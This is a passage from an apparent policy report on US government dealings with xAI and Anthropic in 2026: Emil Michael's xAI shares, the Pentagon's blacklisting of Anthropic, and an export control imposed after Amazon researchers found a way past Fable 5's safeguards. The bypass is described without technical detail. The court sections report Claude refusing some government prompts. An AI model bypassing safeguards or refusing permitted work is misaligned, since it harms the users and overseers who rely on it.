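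The department also had an urgent reason to sign. Claude was then the only model on its classified systems, and the dispute with Anthropic meant the department might soon need a replacement. xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" terms that Anthropic refused, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Gregory Allen, a think-tank analyst who once worked on the Pentagon's AI strategy, told the Journal that he did not consider Grok and Claude equals. Some officials did see a use for Grok's looser behaviour, which made it good at playing an adversary in war games. This evidence suggests that the Pentagon accepted a riskier model because it needed a second supplier and xAI set fewer conditions.

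### The military's need for Grok as a legal argument

Four months later the government cited its own use of Grok as a reason to stop a lawsuit against xAI. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had sued in April 2026, alleging that xAI ran dozens of gas turbines for its data centres near Memphis without the permits and pollution controls that the Clean Air Act requires. On June 15 the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Grok's continued operation was "a matter of paramount national security" (Kanu, 2026, *Trump DOJ supports Musk-owned data center in suit by NAACP*).

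The department claimed that Grok's military version had helped American forces strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours (Kolodny, 2026, *DOJ assists Musk's xAI in NAACP air pollution suit*). Cameron Stanley, the head of the Pentagon's AI office, said in a statement quoted by The Decoder that Grok was one of only four models supporting critical missions on secret and top-secret networks.

The suit is about air pollution, and lawyers trying to win it had good reason to make Grok sound indispensable. Even so, this is unusually direct evidence of an institutional conflict of interest, because the government openly gave its need for a developer's model as a reason not to hold that developer to a law. Someone who wanted to suspend Grok over a safety incident could expect to hear the same argument. The government also strengthened that argument with each new agreement it made, because it then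 had more to lose from an interruption.

In October, Judge Debra Brown let the federal government join the NAACP's pollution suit against xAI but rejected its claim that it could end the suit by itself, according to The Dispute Index's *Judge rejects DOJ's claimed power to end the NAACP's xAI pollution suit* (2026). The Justice Department has also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the department does have that power, Moltzen (2026) reports in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*. xAI's own motion to dismiss then failed, according to Stan (2026) in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. The court has yet to decide whether xAI broke the law. The case survived because the Clean Air Act lets private groups sue polluters without the approval of the federal government, which is xAI's customer. By contrast,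 California's AI safety law leaves enforcement of its reporting duties to the state's Attorney General.

### Emil Michael's shares

Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, manages the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies. A former Uber executive, he later took on building a system for AI incident reports. He owned part of xAI for about his first seven months in office. The dates and values given below for his xAI stake come from IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?*, which draws on his ethics filings.

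| Date | Michael's holdings | The Pentagon and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Discloses xAI shares worth $500,000 to $1 million | |
| May 2025 | Takes office with the shares | |
| July 14, 2025 | Still holds them | Award of up to $200 million |
| December 18, 2025 | Receives a certificate of divestiture | |
| December 22, 2025 | Still holds them | GenAI.mil agreement |
| January 9, 2026 | Sells for $5 million to $25 million | |
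| February 2026 | | Agreement on classified systems |
| June 2026 | Sells shares in Perplexity, an AI search company, for a sum in the same range | |

Officials disclose values in broad brackets, so the March valuation and the sale price could differ by anywhere from $4 million to $24.5 million. Some headlines gave only the top of that range. xAI was a private company, and no public record shows how Michael acquired the shares, how he valued them in March or who bought them.

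The applicable law, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, makes it a crime for an executive-branch official to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter, such as a contract, knowing that it affects the financial interests of the official or the official's spouse or minor child. Under the government's ethics rules, the effect must be direct and predictable. Prosecutors do not have to show that the official took a bribe, acted from greed or made a bad decision. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five if the violation was wilful.

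Section 208 does not ban owning the shares. An official can comply by selling them or through recusal, which means staying out of any matter that affects the shares. In some cases the official's superiors can grant a written waiver if they judge the interest too small to affect the official's work. Small holdings in publicly traded companies are also exempt, but xAI was not publicly traded.

A certificate of divestiture lets an official who sells shares to avoid a conflict postpone the capital gains tax normally due for that year. The Office of Government Ethics must issue the certificate before the sale, and the official must move the proceeds into permitted investments, such as Treasury bonds or diversified funds, within 60 days. If Michael had paid what the shares were worth in March 2025, the postponed tax would be between $0.8 million and $4.9 million at the top federal rate of 20%.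 This gives an official an innocent reason to wait for the certificate before selling. But the certificate does not suspend section 208, so Michael still had to stay out of xAI matters until January 9.

Whether he did so is the main unanswered question. IBTimes UK quotes Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under President George W. Bush, as saying that no decent ethics lawyer would let a defence official keep AI shares while working on AI, because the risk of breaking the criminal law would be very high. The Pentagon ignored a series of specific questions and issued a brief statement in which Parnell said that Michael was "in full compliance with all ethics laws and regulations" and that any claim to the contrary was false. Both men could be right. If Michael recused himself from everything involving xAI, he complied, though it is hard to see how he could then have done much of his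 job. The Pentagon did not describe his part in the December agreement in either its statement or its announcement of the agreement.

No inquiry into the sale appears to have become public by December 2026, though senators did pursue other cases of this kind. In an April 2026 letter published by Senator Duckworth's office (2026), they asked an inspector general to investigate whether the head of the Federal Aviation Administration had deliberately delayed selling airline shares until after a merger. In August, Warren's office published a *Letter to DoD IG re Corruption in Pentagon Awards Process* (2026), but it concerned companies linked to the Trump family.

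There is little sign that the shares changed what the Pentagon bought. The AI office that made the July award joined Michael's organisation only in August 2025, and it gave three other companies the same award. The agreement on classified systems, which mattered most for security, came after he had sold his shares. He also continued to support Grok when he no longer had a known stake in it. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that he told reporters in September 2026 that military users found Grok "way faster" than ChatGPT and Claude.

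The contracts also added little to the value of his shares. Investors valued xAI at more than $200 billion in January 2026. Even if all $200 million had been profit, it would have added at most 0.1% to that value, or about $25,000 on a $25 million stake. A Pentagon endorsement may have reassured investors and raised the value of his shares by more than that, but it cannot plausibly account for most of a gain of at least $4 million.

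The risk to future reports is more serious. Suppose an incident report about Grok, bad enough to cut xAI's value by a tenth, had reached Michael in the autumn of 2025. He would have had to decide whether to act on information that could cost him $500,000 to $2.5 million, based on the price he later received for his shares. He could have avoided that conflict by recusing himself, but the report would then have gone to someone else, probably one of his subordinates.

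### Closeness to Musk

Political favour is the obvious rival explanation for the purchases. Musk spent the first months of 2025 inside the administration, leading its cost-cutting drive, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). In February, Senator Blumenthal warned in *Letter from Blumenthal to xAI* (2025) that Musk's roles in government and at xAI could give the company an advantage over its competitors and influence over its regulators. Blumenthal also called xAI's reply to an earlier letter "unresponsive". Taylor and Ulmer of Reuters reported that Hegseth met Musk and an xAI team at the Pentagon on May 21. In her September letter, Warren quoted a former Pentagon contracting official who said the xAI award "came out of nowhere" after the department had been considering other companies for months.

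The personal ties went beyond Musk. Katie Miller, the wife of White House deputy chief of staff Stephen Miller, went to work for xAI, and a financial disclosure showed she held up to $1 million of its stock, according to Free Press Journal's *Podcaster Katie Miller Vilified ChatGPT For Nine Months*. No public evidence links her husband to the Pentagon's purchases.

Favouritism towards Musk would explain why xAI joined the list late, and why the Pentagon's AI office bought under one administration what it had refused under another. It fits less well with June 2025, when Trump and Musk fell out in public and Trump threatened to cancel all of Musk's government contracts. Musk replied that he might retire the SpaceX capsule that carries most NASA astronauts to the space station. The Pentagon gave xAI its award the following month. If the purchases had depended on friendship, the administration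 had reason to drop them then, and could have used Grok's antisemitic posts as an excuse. The administration's general enthusiasm for AI and the government's reliance on Musk's rockets each explain the award at least as well.

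## Anthropic and the US government: a blacklisting over usage limits and a model halted after a report

In February 2026, the Pentagon agreed to let Grok onto classified systems and tried to shut Anthropic out of defence work in a dispute over two limits Anthropic had set on military use of its model. In June, the Commerce Department restricted two newer Anthropic models about a day after officials heard of a way to bypass the safeguards on one of them, and Anthropic took both offline. The government had used its position as a customer to oppose a developer's restrictions, then used its legal powers a few months later to demand stronger ones.

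### Two limits on military use

The fullest account of the contract dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in which she reviewed the emails and memos from both sides.

The military used Claude under a looser usage policy than ordinary customers did, one that allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and fires without a human decision. The Pentagon used Claude under these limits for about two years. During that time it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and its records contain no finding of a supply chain risk from the company before March 2, 2026.

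The usage limits were written terms that Anthropic could not enforce technically, and it could not see the military's prompts. The government version of Claude recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. If the model had failed dangerously on a military network, the government would have held the evidence and Anthropic would have had little to report.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, began arguing the point by email with Under Secretary Emil Michael on December 4. For the first five weeks of these emails, Michael still held his xAI shares, so he was negotiating with a competitor of a company he partly owned. No public evidence shows that this influenced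 him, and the threats against Anthropic came after he had sold the shares.

Amodei wrote that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. In a detailed email of January 15, he based the proposed limits on Anthropic's knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The email was in substance a capability report, because in it a developer told a government what its model could not yet do safely, but that government was also a customer that wanted to be free to use the model for those same tasks.

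The Pentagon's main answer was that the government makes military decisions, and a supplier should have no veto over a lawful operation. Michael also said that Anthropic suggested at a December meeting that the Pentagon could call the company for permission to make an exception, which he considered impractical in the middle of an operation. He complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation, although Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on similar grounds, arguing that a military faces real uncertainty when the supplier of a critical AI system reserves control over its lawful uses.

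A buyer is entitled to take that position, and Anthropic accepted this. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so the dispute could have ended with Anthropic losing the contract.

### The threats, the designation and OpenAI's agreement

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Lin later noted that these threats are inconsistent, because invoking the Act would treat Claude as essential to national security while the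 designation would treat it as a danger.

Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with the six-month phase-out for the Pentagon. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

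Hegseth's ban on contractors gave the government much more leverage than its own purchases did. Anthropic earns little from government contracts, but many companies that might buy Claude also sell to the military. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures. The company told the court it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures stayed in place.

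Michael, who had been negotiating the contract, set out the written case against Anthropic in a four-page memo dated March 2, three days after the public announcement. He argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, and that the company's risk level had risen because it insisted on its terms and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract, writing that they were "very close here".

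The buyer's negotiator had therefore also judged whether the supplier was dangerous, and kept negotiating after deciding that it was. This is stronger evidence of an institutional conflict of interest than the size of any contract. It also shows that the conflict can lead officials to exaggerate a risk, although the usual fear is that they will overlook one.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a memo to employees that later leaked, Amodei called the deal's safety measures "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge. If OpenAI does control monitoring on classified systems, as it says, the Pentagon has let it see how its model behaves in classified use, which Anthropic never could. That access would help incident reporting more than a usage policy that nobody outside the military can check.

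### Two lawsuits with opposite results

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9. One went to Lin's court in San Francisco and the other to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which has sole jurisdiction over exclusions under the newer law.

| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code | Section 4713 of title 41, from a 2018 supply chain act |
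| Source of the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate information technology |
| First ruling | March 26: blocked the measures | April 8: refused to suspend the exclusion |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on nearly all claims | September 25: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13 |

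Since April, the combined effect of the two courts' rulings has been a partial exclusion that neither court designed. MeriTalk explained after the first rulings that Anthropic could not take Pentagon contracts and defence contractors could not use Claude for Pentagon work, but contractors could use it elsewhere and other federal agencies could use it too. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the D.C. Circuit, in refusing to suspend the exclusion, weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during a war.

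The D.C. Circuit judges disagreed openly at the May 19 hearing. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson harshly criticized his decision.

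The black-box argument applies equally to the models the Pentagon bought instead. In San Francisco the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models. It also backed away from the claim that Anthropic could access a deployed system. The government did not rebut evidence that a deployed Claude model does not change by itself, that Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it.

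Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic mainly for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment. She pointed out that the private talks had stayed respectful and that nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. She also found that the Pentagon had denied the company a fair chance to respond. Congress wrote section 3252 with hostile foreign suppliers in mind, and she found that it did not cover an open disagreement over contract terms or authorise Hegseth to bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic.

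Katsas reached the opposite result in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Henderson dissenting. He wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. The majority thought the risk was real because Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, and the argument over a military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform.

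The courts treated similar evidence very differently. Lin discussed one case from 2025, in which the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Lin saw no sign that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the fix. A military planner might still worry about refusals, but the Pentagon was already testing the model, which is the obvious remedy.

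The disagreement between the courts also affects how freely a developer can warn the government. If Lin is right, the government punished a company for saying in public what it had already told officials in private without penalty. Developers would learn to warn officials only in private, where outsiders cannot check whether anyone acts on the warning. In the D.C. Circuit's view, a developer may criticise the government as long as it accepts the government's terms. But the majority also drew on Anthropic's own descriptions of its safety training, so a company that tells a government customer what its model will refuse to do could be giving the government evidence for excluding it.

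CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association whose members include large technology companies, criticises the September ruling for widening what counts as a supply chain risk and creating uncertainty for contractors. Anthropic similarly argues in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even where nobody has shown hostility or a bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

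### The agencies that wanted Mythos

At least a dozen federal bodies acted on Trump's order within about a week. The Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services were among those that dropped Claude, and the General Services Administration removed it from USAi. The Pentagon kept using Claude during the phase-out.

The ban began to weaken in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic briefed several agencies before letting outsiders use it. On April 17 Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. Around then, according to news reports that Lin cited, the White House's budget office started preparing rules to let agencies use Mythos, and NASA and the NSA began deploying it. NASA had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's services weeks earlier. The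 NSA is part of the department that had declared Anthropic a risk to national security, and the D.C. Circuit had just left that department's exclusion of the company in force.

Lin took the renewed interest as a sign that officials had never really feared sabotage. That seems right, since running a suspected saboteur's hacking model inside the NSA would be reckless. The renewed interest also shows how hard it is for a government to keep a ban on a supplier whose product it badly wants. The White House looked for exceptions within about seven weeks, though nobody had shown that Anthropic had become more trustworthy.

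In September, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had already had his own confrontation with Anthropic. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) described the administration as not entirely aligned on the company.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release and heard no objection. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable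 5* (2026), government testers had also helped probe the safeguards before launch.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what followed from interviews with people on various sides. Amazon told Anthropic first. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because AI-powered attacks could endanger banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and stressed that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other developers' models. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

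Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the company received a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. Amodei spoke to officials several times and argued that the bypass was narrow, according to Fortune (2026). Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the models were offline by about 10 p.m.

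The letter imposed an export control, a tool the government normally uses for weapons technology and advanced chips. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence. The licence requirement applied to any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

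Herrera and Nolan call this the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model. The government relied on export law to do it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told them the letter was "on very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed that law for software that users reach over the internet. The government lifted the controls before any court ruled on them.

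### What Anthropic fixed and what it promised

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but talks had stalled by Tuesday. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, and many security experts say no developer knows how to build them.

Anthropic eventually made a much more modest repair by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to catch the behaviour Amazon had found. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless programming requests. It also says CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

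On June 26 the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day, nearly three weeks after the shutdown. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

Anthropic also made commitments that went well beyond the bypass. It promised selected agencies earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant ways around those safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and a large allocation of computing power for government testing and research. A phone call from another company had led Anthropic to promise more notifications than any federal law required. The commitments also tied Anthropic more closely to the government that would receive those notifications,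 since the two would now share research teams and computers.

### Real risk, an old quarrel or a rival's interest

The government said it acted because the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. An official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, and that models at that level needed to go through the administration so that it could first harden the national security agencies' defences. The concern was serious, because Anthropic had itself said that Mythos-class hacking skills were too dangerous for general release, and Fable 5 was safe for the public only as long as its safeguards held. An official with a day to decide could not know how far the bypass might extend.

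Later evidence suggests that the bypass didn't extend far. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the most worrying result in Amazon's report. Anthropic had shown the report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to it. Anthropic ran those tests in its own defence and itself chose to consult Moussouris. But the government restored the model after a narrow repair, which it is unlikely to have done if it still believed that the bypass exposed the full power of Mythos.

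The order also covered Mythos 5, which the discovery of a way past Fable 5's safeguards could not explain. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only approved partners could use it. Officials were also worried about who those partners were. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on the Washington Post, report that the administration had approved 111 organisations for access to the earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. The NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so Amazon's report seems to have set off a measure that part of the government already wanted.

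This history also makes the contract dispute a less convincing explanation for the June order than it first appears. Some evidence does suggest retaliation. The same administration had called Anthropic a "radical left" company in February, and in June it gave the company 90 minutes and no details. David Sacks, a Trump adviser who had accused Anthropic of scaremongering, also joined the public argument. But Sacks wrote that the administration valued Anthropic's abilities and thought the problem should be easy to resolve, which doesn't suggest retaliation. The Treasury and Commerce departments, not the Pentagon, led the response, and they settled in under three weeks while the Pentagon's blacklisting continued.

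The government's treatment of OpenAI is a better test. Washington also asked OpenAI to restrict its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. OpenAI had a classified-use agreement and much better relations with the administration, so hostility to Anthropic cannot explain why officials wanted to limit powerful models. It could still explain why OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties. Timing is a more innocent possible explanation, since Anthropic's model was already public and a developer that had seen what happened to Anthropic would probably need only a request.

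The suspicion that Amazon acted for commercial advantage is even weaker. GeekWire notes that Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and planned to put in as much as $20 billion more. Amazon also resells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so it lost business in the shutdown. It develops competing models, but a company trying to damage a rival would not normally warn it first, or tell the Treasury Secretary that the same danger applied to everybody. Jassy may not have expected an export ban. Axios did not name the five other callers, so their motives are harder to judge. Any that sold a competing model stood to gain customers.

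The most plausible account combines several of these explanations. Officials worried about what Mythos could do and had lost confidence in how Anthropic shared it. The bypass gave them an urgent reason to act, and poor relations with Anthropic made them less willing to wait for its explanation. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix or pause the model instead of dismissing the finding.

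### A government that could act against a supplier

The June episode is the best American evidence so far against the idea that a government will ignore reports about a model it wants to use. Agencies were adopting Mythos and the White House had been looking for ways around the ban to help them, but the government still stopped Anthropic within a day.

But the export control applied to foreign users and let American agencies keep the models, so *L*, the operations lost by acting in the earlier formula, was close to zero on paper. Anthropic's decision to switch the models off for everyone made the actual loss higher, but American organisations were also the first to get Mythos 5 back. The NSA may even have benefited, since an agency that uses a powerful hacking tool has an advantage when foreigners lack it. The case does not show that officials would order their own staff to stop using a model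 because of a report.

The information that prompted the government to act also came from outside the developer. Anthropic had notified officials of the release and let government testers examine its safeguards, and nobody objected. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then spoke to a cabinet secretary, and the government acted the next day. Most likely, Jassy reached someone with both the authority and the desire to act, while Anthropic's notifications went to people who lacked one or the other. Another possibility is that the testers had examined Fable 5 and reasonably judged it safe. That would fit CAISI's favourable view of the original safeguards, and it would mean that political leaders overrode, or never consulted, the office best able to assess the report.

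The events of February and June give a developer reasons both to report its next problem and to withhold it. In February, Anthropic told the Pentagon that its model was unreliable for certain uses, refused to permit them, and lost its place as a supplier. In June, it learned that all its customers could lose a product in one evening because of a narrow flaw, which is a strong reason to describe a flaw as minor or say nothing until a fix is ready. But it also learned that somebody else may report the flaw first, and that a company would be in a much better position if that happens when it has already told the government and started on a repair.

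## The US testing centre and the National Security Agency: assessors inside a government that uses the models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office with the most experience testing powerful AI models, seems to have tested Anthropic's Fable 5 a few days before the government pushed it offline in June 2026. But according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI's evaluations had little effect on the decision, which presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders were fighting over. That same month, President Trump gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a leading role in a new review of powerful models. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, protects military networks and reportedly uses the developers' models itself.

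### A testing office that also serves the industry

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up in 2023. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. MeriTalk reports that the institute announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. No law required either company to act on what the testers found.

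On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a new name for the testing centre, CAISI, and a new mandate. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that officials had long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and he promised that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation". The centre would test commercial models for "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. It would also be the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, help companies develop voluntary standards, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

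Some of this is to be expected in testing, since a voluntary scheme collapses if the companies stop cooperating. But the mandate gives CAISI an institutional conflict of interest even if it never buys a model. If CAISI published a finding that an American model was dangerous, foreign regulators could cite it to support the rules CAISI is supposed to resist.

The office was expected to turn from AI safety to AI acceleration under its new mandate, but it kept evaluating models and published a study of China's DeepSeek, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. On May 5, 2026, it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect the administration's priorities.

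NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements that let CAISI examine models before and after public release. Developers often supply a version with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. Testing the model is a much better way to learn its capabilities than reading a written summary, because CAISI can check the results itself. By the time of publication, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from across government may take part, so staff of an agency that uses a model can help to assess it.

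In February, the Pentagon agreed to put xAI's Grok on classified systems, three months before CAISI announced its agreement with the company. The military may have run its own tests first, but the timing suggests that models did not have to pass testing by CAISI, the government's main testing office, before the military adopted them.

The May announcement was soon taken down. A person familiar with the matter told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that CAISI had to remove it while the White House worked out its executive order. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department gave no explanation.

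### The end of public reports

In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its evaluations. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that relied on unnamed sources. The sources said CAISI was to pause its public reports while the government carried out the new order, and that the instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction. A White House spokeswoman said on the record only that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

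The security concern is reasonable, because an attacker could learn from a detailed account of how well a model breaks into software which model to use and how. But this concern supports leaving out details better than it supports publishing nothing. On June 26 Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) argues that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work had warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

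Both CAISI evaluations that Budd cites concern DeepSeek. The halt appears to have covered tests of Chinese models too, although an administration that wanted to protect its American suppliers would have had good reason to keep publishing unflattering tests of their Chinese competitors. So a wish to shield suppliers is not the best explanation for the halt. Rivalry between offices is at least as plausible, because some officials told the Journal that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Whatever the motive, outsiders can no longer learn from CAISI what it has found in any developer's model.

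By November CAISI was still not publishing. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Transformer reports that CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings its total for 2026 to about $15 million.

The office also lacked a permanent director. The White House had removed one in April after four days, and the replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST was also serving as acting director. In the autumn the office became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes the order that preceded the change, under which the executive branch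 uses "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

Two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings in deference to the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. The account rests on those two sources, and no example of an altered finding has appeared. CAISI's distance from the White House also did little to help it in June, when it had tested the model but other people made the decision. Still, an informal reporting line would make interference hard to detect, because an official could ask for a softer conclusion without giving a formal instruction.

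### How the June review works

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing the strongest models. They had to consult NIST's director, who oversees CAISI, among other officials, but the order does not name CAISI.

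The White House finished the framework in August and briefed companies on it, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that the White House still had not released the text. The right-hand column below therefore relies on what people familiar with the briefing told reporters, mostly as collected in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026).

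| Step | Order of June 2 | Framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which models qualify | The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk |
| Coming forward | A developer may ask whether a model in development qualifies | Developers should submit models that are nearly ready for launch |
| Access | Up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners" | Up to 30 days, in a secure environment that logs all access and limits use by the developer's own staff |
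| Reviewing | No reviewer named | Several administration officials, not a single agency |
| Choosing early users | The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together | List of partners unpublished |
| A bad result | No consequence stated | None mentioned |

A "covered frontier model" is one that the NSA's director judges capable enough to go through this process. The order bases that judgement on cyber capability alone, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. The framework's reference to national security risk could be broader, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either that phrase or "state-of-the-art".

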